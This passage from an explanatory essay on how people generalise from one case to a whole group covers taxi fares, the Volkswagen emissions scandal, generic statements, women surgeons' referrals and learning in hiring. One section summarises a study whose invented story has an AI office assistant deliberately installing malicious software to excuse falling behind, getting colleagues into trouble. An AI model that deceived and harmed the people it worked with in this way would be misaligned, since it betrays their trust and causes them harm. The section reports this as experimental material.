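To choose the group, the visitor can ask what most likely led the driver to charge €30, and who else is affected by the same cause. If the office told him to, the group is the cooperative. If the town never inspects prices, the group includes the restaurants and souvenir shops. If he rents his car by the day and has to earn the rent back, the group is all drivers with that kind of contract, including those in other towns. If he has gambling debts, the visitor may learn nothing about anybody else from the ride.

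The choice of group makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose the country has 200 cooperatives of 40 drivers each, 5 per cent of all drivers overcharge, and overcharging usually starts in the office, so that ρ within a cooperative is 0.83. By the rule for one case, the visitor should expect 84 per cent of this cooperative's other 39 drivers to overcharge. But that adds only about 32 to the expected number of overchargers among the country's 8,000 drivers, so a visitor who already knew the national rate should raise it from 5 to 5.4 per cent. The visitor could reasonably say "the drivers in this cooperative overcharge", but not "the drivers in this country overcharge".

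When several causes are plausible, the next observation should help distinguish between them. Another taxi in the same town won't do that, because all the town's drivers belong to the cooperative. Lunch would be more informative, because fair prices at the restaurant would make lax inspection a less likely explanation. A fair taxi fare in the next town would count against any cause that affects the whole country.

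A group can also be too small. The cooperative's chairman may say that the problem lies with the men he hired last spring, or with this one man. Some description will always fit only the culprit, so the chairman also needs a cause to justify his choice of group. If the new men learned the trade from the old ones, he has no reason to limit the problem to the men hired last spring.

People often choose the group by a visible label. For example, after a woman surgeon's patient dies, doctors refer fewer patients to other women surgeons.

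### What Volkswagen's cheating cost BMW and Mercedes

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting some 500,000 diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that kept nitrogen oxide emissions low during the official test and let them rise on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception two days later. In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2019), Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues used the scandal to measure how far one firm's misconduct damages others. They looked at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the other German makes on the American market. German carmakers had advertised "German engineering" for years, so buyers could easily think of them as a group.

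The economists first compared sales growth, leaving out Volkswagen and its sister brands Audi and Porsche. Before the scandal, sales of the other German makes had grown at about the same rate as sales of non-German ones. Afterwards, their growth was 9.2 percentage points lower than that of the non-German makes. The gap was still 8.4 points when they left out diesel cars, so buyers weren't simply avoiding diesel.

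This comparison probably hides some of the damage. Someone who no longer wants a Volkswagen is more likely to switch to a BMW than to a Ford, so the scandal also sent customers to the other German makers. To separate the damage from this gain, the economists built a model of how households choose a car, using surveys that recorded the car each household bought and the other car it had considered most seriously. The model scores each car on its price, weight, power and fuel economy, and the score can shift after the scandal for Volkswagen's group, for other German makes and for diesels.

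The score of the other German cars fell by 0.327. An extra $10,000 on the price lowers a car's score by 1.59 on average, so the fall was equivalent to a price rise of $2,057. For Volkswagen's own cars, the equivalent price rise was $3,057. If these figures are right, the other German makers, which nobody had accused, lost about two-thirds as much value to buyers as Volkswagen, which had confessed.

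Bachmann and colleagues then applied these changes to the market of 2014, the last full year before the scandal. The loss of reputation alone would have cost the other German makers 244,607 sales, or 34.6 per cent of the year's total. They would have gained 77,342 sales from customers leaving Volkswagen, so the net loss would have been 23.5 per cent. The 34.6 per cent is therefore a simulated loss, larger than the one the makers would have seen in their accounts.

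The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The $2,057 estimate has a wide margin of error, from about zero to roughly $4,200. The simulated net loss is more than twice the growth gap in the simple comparison. The model also compares 2016 with 2010 to 2014, so anything else that made German cars less attractive in 2016 would count as an effect of the scandal.

### Whether the buyers had a reason

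Bachmann and colleagues argue that buyers had no information that implicated BMW or Mercedes. The university researchers whose work led to Volkswagen's exposure had tested two Volkswagen diesels, which failed, and a BMW diesel, which passed. BMW and Mercedes mostly sold larger cars, which had room for a system that treats the exhaust with a urea solution (AdBlue). Volkswagen had developed a different system for its smaller cars, but its engineers never got it to work as well. On this account, Volkswagen cheated because of a technical problem that the other two did not have.

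Buyers don't seem to have suspected the other German makes of cheating either, though people seem to have become less fond of German cars in general. Google searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed within their normal range. In the two weeks after the news, the share of Twitter posts about the other German makes that were positive fell by 3.5 percentage points, from about 12 per cent in August, but the share that were negative did not rise. Negative posts about Volkswagen rose steeply.

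Some later findings were less favourable to the other makers. According to the EPA's *Daimler AG and Mercedes-Benz USA, LLC Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*, Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, settled a case in 2020 over cheating on emission tests and undisclosed defeat devices in about 250,000 American diesels. Arkansas Online's *Daimler agrees to pay US $1.5B* reports that, according to the company, the settlement did not determine whether its cars had such devices. BMW faced a smaller controversy in 2018 over what it called a software mistake in about 11,000 cars, none of them in the United States.

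In *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission found that the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen's group had broken the law together from June 2009 to October 2014 by coordinating the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. This could limit how far they cleaned exhaust gases beyond what the law required. The fines came to €875 million, and Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

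So these companies did share a cause of misconduct, since they agreed on the tanks in joint working groups. A buyer in 2015 who distrusted all three happened to pick out the members of a real cartel, but had no evidence of it. The cartel also concerned a different offence in a different market, and the Commission had seen no sign that the makers coordinated on defeat devices. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group maintains that its tanks were always well above the agreed sizes, which would mean that the members did not all behave alike even within the cartel. Their regular meetings to agree on exhaust technology would have been a decent reason to suspect all three, if anyone outside had known about them. Their nationality was a poor reason, even though it led to much the same list.

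A British case shows that grouping carmakers by nationality can match the offence poorly. About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued makers from Germany, France, the United States, Japan and other countries, and none alleged a device identical to Volkswagen's. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the judge, Cockerill (2026), examined sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. She held that a device is a defeat device only if its purpose is to make the emission controls work better when it senses the test. On that reading, most of the allegations failed. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the owners, counts prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample cars, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën.

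On a wider definition, there would be defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer, according to the summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The guilty makers are German and French on the narrower definition but come from four countries on the wider one. A laboratory test that differs from ordinary driving would explain the wider list, and every maker in Europe faced such a test. The sample can't show which country's makers were worst, because the court chose the four lead manufacturers to cover a range of technologies. In October the court refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

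### One bad assistant

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested how far people generalise from one AI to others. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do them.

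In the second experiment, 684 people were given nearly the same story about an assistant called Ezal and rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The immorality ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
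| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one human assistant's misconduct made people think worse of human assistants, almost as much as one chatbot's misconduct made them think worse of chatbots. In the second, people thought worse of all AIs when the wrongdoer, Ezal, was described as an AI, but their opinion of humanity did not clearly change when Ezal was described as a human. Participants who read about the bad AI also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern.

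Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. This may be true, but they did not test it. A simpler explanation is that people have met thousands of humans, and most have far less experience with AIs. The Princeton students likewise generalised less about the university they knew well. Even after the misconduct, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally.

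The experiments have other limits. The second experiment gave the assistant a name, widened the group and asked about both groups at once, so it can't show which of these changes stopped participants from judging the human race by Ezal's behaviour. All participants read an invented story about one office and answered straight away. The researchers also excluded about 18 per cent of recruits, mainly for failing comprehension questions about the story.

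In 2023, the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found a related difference for mistakes rather than misconduct. Across 13 experiments, more than 3,000 participants read about a wrong decision in a government welfare programme. They generalised more from an AI's failure to other AIs than from an official's failure to other officials. They also saw algorithms as more alike than people are.

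Algorithms are sometimes very alike. Copies of one chatbot run on the same software, so if the software caused the misconduct, one copy is very good evidence about the others, just as one faulty meter is if the cooperative bought 40 of the same model. Chatbots from two companies have less in common, and a chatbot and a program that sorts welfare claims may have almost nothing in common. Ezal's misconduct is therefore weak evidence for accusing "AIs" in general.

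### Sentences that give no number

Once the visitor has chosen a group, the conclusion still needs a verb and, ideally, a quantity, which most people leave out. On the day of the cartel decision, the campaign group Transport & Environment published *Carmakers cannot be trusted after €875m fine for delaying cleaner cars* (2021). The decision concerned three German car groups, but the headline is about carmakers in general. It doesn't include "all" or "most", so finding one honest carmaker would not refute it.

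Linguists call such a sentence a *generic*. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie pointed out that the share of members with a trait does not determine whether people accept a generic about it. People agree that ducks lay eggs but not that ducks are female, although only female ducks lay eggs. They also agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although about 99 per cent of mosquitoes don't. Leslie's explanation is that people generalise from very few cases when a trait is dangerous and they think the other members could have it too. This makes sense for mosquitoes, since ignoring the warning may be far worse than wearing long sleeves. She argued that the same habit produces prejudice when a few members of an ethnic or religious group commit a terrible crime.

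In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman tested how little evidence people need to accept a general statement about a group. They told participants, for instance, that 30 per cent of lorches, an invented animal, had purple feathers, and asked whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. People often said yes, even when the figure was 10 per cent, and more readily if the feathers were dangerous or if no other animal had them. Other participants learned only that lorches have purple feathers, and estimated on average that more than 90 per cent do.

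A sentence of this kind can therefore lead a listener to overestimate a number without anyone lying. A visitor who knows that 12 of the 40 drivers overcharge may sincerely say that the drivers there overcharge, and a friend who hears this may assume that at least 36 do.

People can also misremember a careful sentence as a more general one. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, describe an experiment in which people tried to memorise generic statements and statements beginning with "many", all about invented animals. Participants misremembered 63.5 per cent of the "many" statements as generics, and made the opposite mistake much less often. A distracting task made no significant difference, which suggests that people drop the "many" without deliberate thought.

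Not everyone thinks generics need a special explanation. The cognitive scientists Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman proposed in 2019 that a generic means only that a trait is common enough, and that listeners work out how common from what they know about similar groups. Hardly any kind of animal carries the West Nile virus, so even 1 per cent is remarkable. Half of nearly every species is female, so it is unremarkable that half of ducks are. The proposal also accounts for the lorches, since a listener who knows nothing about a trait may reasonably guess that either all members of a species have it or none do. Whichever explanation is right, the speaker and the listener can have very different percentages in mind.

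### Whether generics suggest an inner nature

Some psychologists think that generics not only exaggerate but also make a group's traits seem inborn. In a 2012 study, Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek read four-year-olds and adults a picture book about invented people called Zarpies, who differed in age, sex and skin colour. One version had sentences such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and another had "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Several days later, those who had heard the generics were more likely to think that such traits came from being a Zarpie and that a Zarpie baby would have them no matter who raised it.

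Psychologists call this *essentialism*, the belief that members of a group share an inner nature that makes them what they are. An essentialist in effect assumes a high ρ for nearly every trait. On learning that one Zarpie fears ladybugs, an essentialist will infer that the others do too, and may also expect one Zarpie's dishonesty to run through the whole people. In a further experiment, researchers led some parents to think of Zarpies this way. Those parents used more generics when they talked to their children about Zarpies, so the belief could pass from parents to children.

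Other researchers have found weaker effects. Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil reported in 2019 that a generic leads people to treat an unfamiliar group as a real kind, but not always as one with an inborn nature. People can just as readily see it as a kind that society has made, such as a profession. In 2021 the psychologist Elena Hoicka, the philosopher Jennifer Saul and colleagues found that generics about invented groups made people generalise more but not essentialise more. Phrases that signal a high proportion had the same effect.

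Saul had already argued that generics are not uniquely harmful, since a bigot can also do damage with "most" and "many". Her point counts against trying to cure prejudice by banning a form of sentence. But a count such as "12 of the 40 drivers overcharge" is easier to check than a generic such as "drivers there overcharge", and a listener who turned 12 drivers into 36 would notice the change.

### The same habit in scientific papers

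Scientists write in generics too. In 2019 the psychologist Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89 per cent described their results with generics, though 73 per cent did not mention the participants' race. In a later experiment, readers judged a finding more important when it was stated as a generic, which gives researchers a reason to write this way.

Peters and colleagues think that incentives are only part of the explanation, and that people generalise by default, even scientists who are trying to be careful. Besides the evidence on memory and lorches, they offer a theoretical argument. Stating exactly which of 100 people a claim holds for would mean choosing among 2^100 possible subsets, which is more than 10^30. No one can do that, so everyone leaves out most of the qualifications that might matter.

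The argument explains why no general claim is ever fully qualified, but it doesn't justify leaving out easy qualifications. Writing "students at one American university", for example, takes no computation. Peters and colleagues accept this in effect, since they reserve the word "bias" for overgeneralising that people could avoid. They also point out a difficulty for their own view. If people generalised from everyone automatically, those who hold a stereotype would readily generalise from someone who contradicts it, but they don't. So what people already believe, or want to believe, must affect which cases they generalise from.

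A good wording for the result of the taxi experiment in Athens is "Drivers overcharged about one 'foreigner' in five", which gives the act, the kind of passenger and the rate, and stays in the past tense. "Athens taxi drivers cheat foreigners" leaves out the rate and presents what happened on 348 rides as a general habit.

### From "most offenders are Gs" to "most Gs offend"

Even a sentence that includes a quantity can reverse the relationship it describes. Suppose a population of 100,000 includes 10,000 members of a group G.

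| | Offenders | People | Share who offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gs | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Others | 30 | 90,000 | 0.03% |
| Everyone | 60 | 100,000 | 0.06% |

Half of the offenders are Gs. If one more G offended, a newspaper could truthfully write "most offenders are Gs", and many readers would take away something closer to "most Gs offend", even though 99.7 per cent of Gs don't. A G is also nine times as likely to offend as someone outside the group, but quoting only that figure can leave an impression as false as "most Gs offend".

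The two shares are related by a simple formula:

share of Gs who offend = share of offenders who are Gs × (number of offenders ÷ number of Gs)

Here that is 0.5 × 60/10,000, or 0.3 per cent. The two shares can be equal only if there are as many offenders as Gs, or if no G offends. The answer cannot exceed the number of offenders divided by the number of Gs, which is tiny when offenders are rare and the group is large. Even if all 60 offenders were Gs, 99.4 per cent of the group would be innocent. A reader can do this check in a few seconds with rough figures for the number of offenders and the size of the group.

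A person who avoided all Gs would avoid 30 offenders and 9,970 harmless people, or about 332 harmless people for each offender, and would still be exposed to the other 30 offenders. The ninefold difference matters more to an inspector who can check only 1,000 people. The inspector would expect to find three offenders by checking Gs, but at most one by checking others. This doesn't settle whether it is fair to single people out in this way.

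### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer built a model of this mistake in 2016. They assume that when people think of a group, they first think of what distinguishes it from another group. One of their examples is the stereotype that Irish people have red hair. About 10 per cent do, compared with about 1 per cent of people elsewhere, so red hair is the most distinctive Irish hair colour even though most Irish people don't have it.

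In a simple form of the model, which the economists used in later work, people start from the true share of each type in the group. They divide it by that type's share in the comparison group, raise the ratio to a power θ (theta), and multiply the true share by the result. They then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. When θ is 0, the estimates equal the true shares, and a larger θ shifts them further towards the group's distinctive types. For the Gs, the ratio is 9 for offending and just under 1 for not offending.

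| θ | Estimated share of Gs who offend |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 20% |

In an extreme version, people think only of the most distinctive type and estimate that 100 per cent of the group offends, when the actual figure is 30 in 10,000.

The model implies that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth", because it predicts distortion only when groups really differ. It therefore does not account for Hamilton and Gifford's result. Their two invented groups had the same share of undesirable acts, so the ratio was 1 and the model predicts no distortion, yet the students still thought worse of the smaller group. The model better fits political beliefs in the United States, where people exaggerate real differences between liberals and conservatives.

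It also implies that a group's reputation depends on how neighbouring groups behave. Suppose 5 per cent of the cooperative's drivers overcharge. If 1 per cent do in the next town, people with a θ of 1 will estimate that 22 per cent do here. If 20 per cent do in the next town, they will estimate 1 per cent, although the cooperative's drivers behave the same in both cases.

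## Revising a view of a group after good and bad encounters

Once the visitor has a view of the cooperative's drivers, each further ride should change it a little. Under the rule for one case, an overcharger raises the expected share of overchargers, m, by ρ(1 − m), and an honest driver lowers it by ρm. The table uses a ρ of 0.05.

| Share of overchargers expected beforehand | After one overcharger | After one honest driver |
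|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 4.75% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 81% | 76% |

The more surprising ride should move the estimate further. If a visitor thinks 5 per cent of drivers overcharge, one overcharger should move that estimate 19 times as far as one honest driver, and it will then take 19 honest rides to bring it back to 5 per cent. If a visitor thinks 80 per cent overcharge, an honest driver should move the estimate four times as far as an overcharger. The order of the rides doesn't matter if the visitor starts from a beta distribution, because only the counts enter the estimate. Two visitors who start with the same distribution and each have one bad ride and three honest ones should end up with the same view, even if one had the bad ride first and the other had it last.

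### How far one member moves opinion

In 2016 the psychologists Kylie McIntyre, Stefania Paolini and Miles Hewstone combined more than 30 years of laboratory experiments in which people learned something about one or more members of a stigmatised group and then judged the group. The experiments included 107 tests with 5,393 participants. The correlation between learning about the members and judging the group accordingly was 0.28, which psychologists call a medium-sized effect. If half the participants in an experiment read about a likeable member and half don't, this means that about 72 per cent of the readers will think better of the group than the average non-reader does, compared with 50 per cent if reading had no effect.

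People do generalise from a few members, but opinions still overlap a good deal. The average correlation is probably not inflated much, because the researchers counted every result that wasn't statistically significant as zero, which pulls the average down. In a few studies with several measures, though, they used the one the study had focused on, which may push it up. Neither the group people judged nor how they learned about its members made a clear difference. The correlation can't show whether people generalised too much, because the participants mostly gave opinions, which can't be checked against a true value.

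People's view of the group shifted most when they learned about several moderately atypical members. A perfectly typical member gives people no reason to change their minds. A very atypical one gives them a strong reason, but they tend to treat that person as an exception, so their view of the group hardly changes.

### Exceptions

In a 1983 study, Renee Weber and Jennifer Crocker gave people descriptions of members of an occupation, such as corporate lawyers, that included some facts at odds with the stereotype. For some people, these facts were spread over many lawyers, and for others, a few lawyers had nearly all of them. Both groups read the same number of these facts, but people changed their view of lawyers more when the facts were spread out. People still see a lawyer who is unusual in one respect as a lawyer like the others, but they put one who is unusual in many respects in a category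 of his own. Psychologists call this *subtyping*.

Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson showed in 1995 how little information people need to treat someone who doesn't fit a stereotype as an exception. Participants read about an introverted lawyer, which conflicts with the stereotype of lawyers. Those who learned nothing else about him came to think of lawyers as somewhat more introverted. Those who also learned the size of his firm did not change their view of lawyers, whether the firm was small or large. Small and large firms can't both explain why a lawyer is introverted, so participants were using the firm's size as an excuse.

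In later experiments, Kunda and Oleson found that an extreme exception can strengthen a stereotype. People who were already convinced that public relations agents are outgoing became more convinced after reading about an extremely shy one. This fits McIntyre and colleagues' review, which found that cues that led people to count a member as part of the group moved their opinion of the group towards that member, while cues that led them to leave the member out moved it away. Someone who decides that a charming foreigner "isn't like the others" may then think less of the others, because they look worse by comparison.

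Sometimes a case really is an exception. If the visitor's one honest driver had a policeman in the front seat, the ride shows little about what he charges otherwise. To treat a ride as an exception, the visitor needs a cause that would have affected that ride and not the rest, and that the visitor would also have accepted if the ride had gone the other way. It helps to keep count of the exceptions, because they can distort the estimate even when every excuse is true. Suppose a visitor takes 20 rides and five drivers overcharge, a share of 25 per cent. If the visitor excuses ten of the 15 honest drivers, because one was a student, another was new to the town and so on, the share among the remaining rides is 50 per cent.

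### Bad encounters and good ones

Paolini and McIntyre (2019) combined 59 experimental tests, with 3,012 participants, of whether people generalise more from bad members of a group than from good ones. For stigmatised groups, bad experiences had more effect than good ones. The reverse was true for admired groups.

The results fit better with the idea that people defend what they already believe, giving more weight to a member who confirms the group's reputation than to one who contradicts it. They count against the idea that people are simply cautious and take any bad encounter as a warning, because a cautious person should also react strongly to bad behaviour by members of admired groups.

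Under the rule for one case, the participants should have done the reverse. Someone who expects the worst of a group should find a good encounter more surprising and learn more from it, as in the last row of the table. Good behaviour may be easier to fake, since a crooked driver might charge the right fare when he thinks his passenger knows it. But that would not justify the participants' response, because a good encounter with a member of an admired group should then count for little too, and it had the larger effect.

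Outside the laboratory, people can also decide whether to meet the group again. Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, combined 238 samples totalling 152,985 people. People who had good contact with another group were less prejudiced against it, and those who had bad contact were more prejudiced. The link was stronger for bad contact, especially where people could opt out of further meetings or had a reason to want to. The difference was also larger for stigmatised and low-status groups, for groups whose members can't hide that they belong, and in informal settings with people who were not close.

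Paolini and colleagues take their explanation from a model that Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisations, published in 2005. After a pleasant meeting, people go back and learn more, so their view comes to be based on many varied experiences and is usually moderate. After an unpleasant one, they stay away, so their view is still based on one or two bad experiences. This happens even if they remember everything accurately and give good and bad experiences equal weight.

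Most studies of real contact can't prove that the contact caused the attitude, because a prejudiced person may get into more quarrels or remember an ordinary conversation as a quarrel. The 2019 analysis is stronger on this point because it covered experiments, in which researchers decided who had the bad experience.

People report good contact with other groups more often than bad, so prejudice in a society may fall even if a bad encounter changes people's views more than a good one does. For example, if one bad encounter cancelled out three good ones, people who had four good encounters for every bad one would come to see the group more favourably. But this is an average, and someone who avoids the group after one bad encounter won't have the good ones that could offset it.

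### A patient's death under a woman surgeon

*Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market* (Sarsons, 2017) studied a case where the same event happens to members of two groups. American physicians refer patients to a surgeon when they think an operation is needed. Sarsons treated the number of patients a physician sent to a surgeon as a sign of the physician's confidence in that surgeon. The data were claims from 2008 to 2012 for a fifth of the patients on fee-for-service Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans.

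Sarsons matched each woman surgeon whose patient had died within seven days of an operation with a male surgeon whose patient had also died. Both had the same specialty and performed the same or a very similar procedure, on patients of the same sex and broad racial category. They were also roughly similar in experience, in their patients' age and risk of dying, and in how many patients the referring physician had previously sent them. This gave 7,757 pairs. The analysis concentrates on physicians who had sent the surgeon fewer than ten patients, because physicians who knew a surgeon well reacted less.

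Before a patient's death, male and female surgeons each received an average of 0.65 patients per quarter from the referring physician. Afterwards the women received 0.22 fewer, a fall of 34 per cent, while the men received 0.10 more. The gap lasted for at least a year and a half. Physicians also reacted to deaths under male surgeons, whose referrals would normally have grown by more than this. Compared with similar surgeons whose patients had survived, men received 0.22 fewer patients per quarter and women 0.60 fewer. Sarsons estimated that a man had to have three patient deaths before physicians treated him like a woman with one.

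Sarsons also looked at unexpectedly good outcomes, in which a patient among the riskiest 1 per cent survived and did not return to hospital within 30 days. Male surgeons then received about 0.60 more patients per quarter and female surgeons about 0.35 more. Physicians therefore reacted more strongly to women's failures and to men's successes.

After a female surgeon's patient died, the physicians also became less likely to refer patients to other women in her specialty whom they had never used before. The share of their new referrals going to these women fell by about eight percentage points, or 53 per cent. A death under a male surgeon did not change how often they referred patients to new male surgeons. Referrals to women in other specialties fell by 20 per cent, which could be chance, and women with whom a physician had worked for a long time did not lose referrals. An unexpected success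 by one woman had no clear effect on referrals to other women, although Sarsons notes that a physician might think better of all of them and still send the next patient to the one who succeeded.

### What a careful physician would have concluded

Careful reasoning from few cases would produce part of this pattern. Women made up 17 per cent of the surgeons in the data, and the average physician sent patients to 15.5 different men a year but only 2.5 women. Suppose a physician's initial view of each sex counts as much as experience with 19 surgeons, as it does when ρ is 0.05, and the physician then works with surgeons for a year. The next case should move the view of women 1/22.5 of the way towards that case, and the view of men 1/35.5 of the way. If the physician instead works with new surgeons every year for ten years, the fractions are 1/45 and 1/175, so one case should count about four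 times as much for women. This is why the Princeton students could reasonably generalise more about the other university.

Physicians have met few women surgeons, which explains why one woman's result affects their view of other women surgeons more than one man's result affects their view of other men. But physicians who know little about women surgeons should also learn a lot from their successes, and those in the data did not clearly do so.

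The number of earlier cases also does not explain the reaction to the surgeon herself. Sarsons had matched male and female surgeons on how many patients the physician had sent them, so the physician presumably thought equally well of both. A physician who follows the rules of probability could still react more to a woman's failures and a man's successes in two situations. The first, in which the physician believes that women are better surgeons on average and so finds a death under a woman more surprising, fits the referrals poorly. Women should then have received more than their share of patients, but they received about 10 per cent, when their numbers and working hours would suggest at least 15. The physicians who sent the most patients to women also reacted least to a death, although on this account they should have been the most surprised.

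Alternatively, the physician might believe that with each result, uncertainty about men's abilities falls relative to uncertainty about women's. Sarsons considers this a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold for the distributions such models usually use. The surgeons' results, adjusted for patient risk, support neither belief. Women's average was very slightly higher than men's, and their results varied very slightly less. Sarsons therefore concludes that the physicians may have reasoned correctly, but only from false beliefs.

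Sarsons also checked some innocent explanations for the gap. The men may have had sicker patients in ways the claims do not record, but this would account for the gap only if a patient whose recorded risk was in the lowest tenth really belonged in about the seventh tenth. Women were slightly less likely than men to lose another patient, so a death does not seem to be a worse sign for a woman's future patients. Other physicians in the area kept sending women patients at the same rate, so the women probably had not lost confidence and turned patients away.

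Sarsons suggests *attribution bias* as the explanation. When a result is about what the physician expected, the physician learns from it in the normal way. When it is a surprise, the physician has to decide whether it was due to skill or luck, and a stereotype can influence the decision. A patient's death then seems due to poor skill if the surgeon is a woman and bad luck if the surgeon is a man, while an unexpected success seems due to luck for a woman and skill for a man. A woman's failures therefore affect the physician's view of female surgeons more than her successes do, and because there are few female surgeons, each one affects that view more. Together, these two effects would explain the whole pattern. Sarsons does not test the explanation directly, and other models also fit the data.

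The female surgeons lost income. They also lost practice, since surgeons learn by operating and the physician sent them safer patients and easier operations after a death. Patients may have been worse off too. In the year after a female surgeon's patient died, the average ability of the surgeons the physician referred patients to fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, though this result is only marginally significant.

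### How avoidance keeps an error alive

A physician who stops referring patients to new women surgeons will not find out whether they are good. Even an employer who weighs the evidence correctly can stop hiring from a group and so not find out whether its other members are good.

Suppose an employer can hire from a familiar group, whose workers succeed 50 per cent of the time, or an unfamiliar one, whose workers succeed 70 per cent of the time. The employer knows the first rate but not the second, and starts by treating every possible value of the second as equally likely, so the first estimate of it is 50 per cent. The employer hires from the unfamiliar group, one worker at a time, as long as the estimate for that group is at least 50 per cent.

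The first worker from the unfamiliar group fails for 30 per cent of such employers. Their estimate of the group's success rate drops to one in three, which is the right figure after one failure. The familiar group now looks better, so they go back to hiring from it, which is also sensible if they are thinking only of the next hire. They see no more workers from the unfamiliar group, so their estimate never changes. Twenty years later they still believe that two in three of these workers fail, when the true figure is three in ten.

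The other 70 per cent of employers hire again, but some have bad luck later. One success followed by two failures, for example, lowers the estimate to 40 per cent. About 43 per cent of all employers (3/7) eventually see failures outnumber successes and give up on a group that is better than the one they go back to. The rest keep hiring, and their estimates approach 70 per cent. The average estimate among those who gave up is 36 per cent. Across all employers, the average settles at about 55 per cent, well below the true 70 per cent, even though every employer followed the rules of probability after every hire.

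Errors in the other direction don't last. If the unfamiliar group's workers succeed only 30 per cent of the time, some employers will be lucky with their first hire and think too well of the group. But they will go on hiring from it, and sooner or later the failures will outnumber the successes. Across all employers, this takes an average of two and a half hires.

Denrell and the organisation theorist James March had called this the *hot-stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on a hot one or a cold one. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, applied the idea in a model of the labour market where employers know how productive one group of workers is and learn about the other by hiring. Employers who have good experiences hire more from the second group, which corrects any overestimate of its productivity, while those who have bad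 experiences hire less, so their underestimates persist. Lepage also tested the model in an experimental labour market, with some participants acting as employers, and found support for its main predictions.

Economists usually distinguish employers who dislike a group from employers who judge individuals by the group's average, and often assume that the latter know the average. In Lepage's model, employers judge by the average but have it wrong, so their prejudice looks like an ordinary mistaken estimate.

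### Managers in American shops

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the same thing in the records of an American retailer with over 4,000 stores, where department managers choose their own staff. The main analysis follows 7,615 managers who began hiring between 2009 and 2016 and the 138,323 black and white workers they hired.

Staff turnover was very high and replacing someone is expensive, so it is bad for the manager when a worker quits or loses the job within three months. In this sample, 21 per cent of black hires and 19 per cent of white hires did so. If a third of hires are black, as they were here, race accounts for about 0.06 per cent of the variation in early departures. By the rule for one case, one early departure should raise a well-informed manager's estimate of the early-departure rate in the worker's racial group by a twentieth of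 a percentage point.

Managers reacted far more strongly. After a bad first experience with black workers, they hired about 14 per cent fewer black workers over their next three hiring rounds, and about 5 per cent fewer over the three after that. In the next round, about a third of them hired at least one black worker, a share roughly 15 percentage points lower than among other managers. Two and a half years later, they were still less likely to have hired any. A bad first experience with white workers had no clear effect, and neither did a good first experience with workers of either race. Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences alone reduced later hiring of black workers by 7.3 per cent, or about 1,000 workers a year.

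These managers may have been prejudiced from the start, but Benson and Lepage's tests show that this doesn't explain the pattern. If prejudiced managers had driven out their first black workers, they should also have taken longer to hire a black worker in the first place and had the same trouble repeatedly. Benson and Lepage found neither. Managers who had had a bad experience were less likely to have another with their later black hires, probably because they now hired only black applicants who seemed exceptionally good.

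The effect was largest among managers with little experience and in areas with few black residents, as we would expect if people learn most from a new case when they have seen few before. Managers reacted only to their own hires, not to those of other managers in the same store. They seem not to have used the store's combined experience, which was much better evidence than any one manager's.

### False impressions without a bad experience

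People can come to think badly of a group that has never treated them badly. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, invited online participants to a fictional city with four invented peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, participants met one person, who either helped their business, earning a cent, or did not. In the main version, members of all four groups helped 90 per cent of the time. Some participants chose whom to meet, and a computer chose for the others.

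| | Visits to each group, most to least | Estimated help out of 100, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose | 22, 10, 7, 5 | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| Computer chose | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 93, 88, 83, 76 |

Because the researchers ranked the groups separately for each participant, some differences between groups would appear even among people with no bias. The computer's choices show how large those differences would be, and the participants who chose for themselves saw far larger ones. They had found a group that helped, stayed with it and learned little about the rest. They lost almost nothing by doing so, because the other groups would have helped just as often, but they ended up thinking that one group in the city was half as helpful as another.

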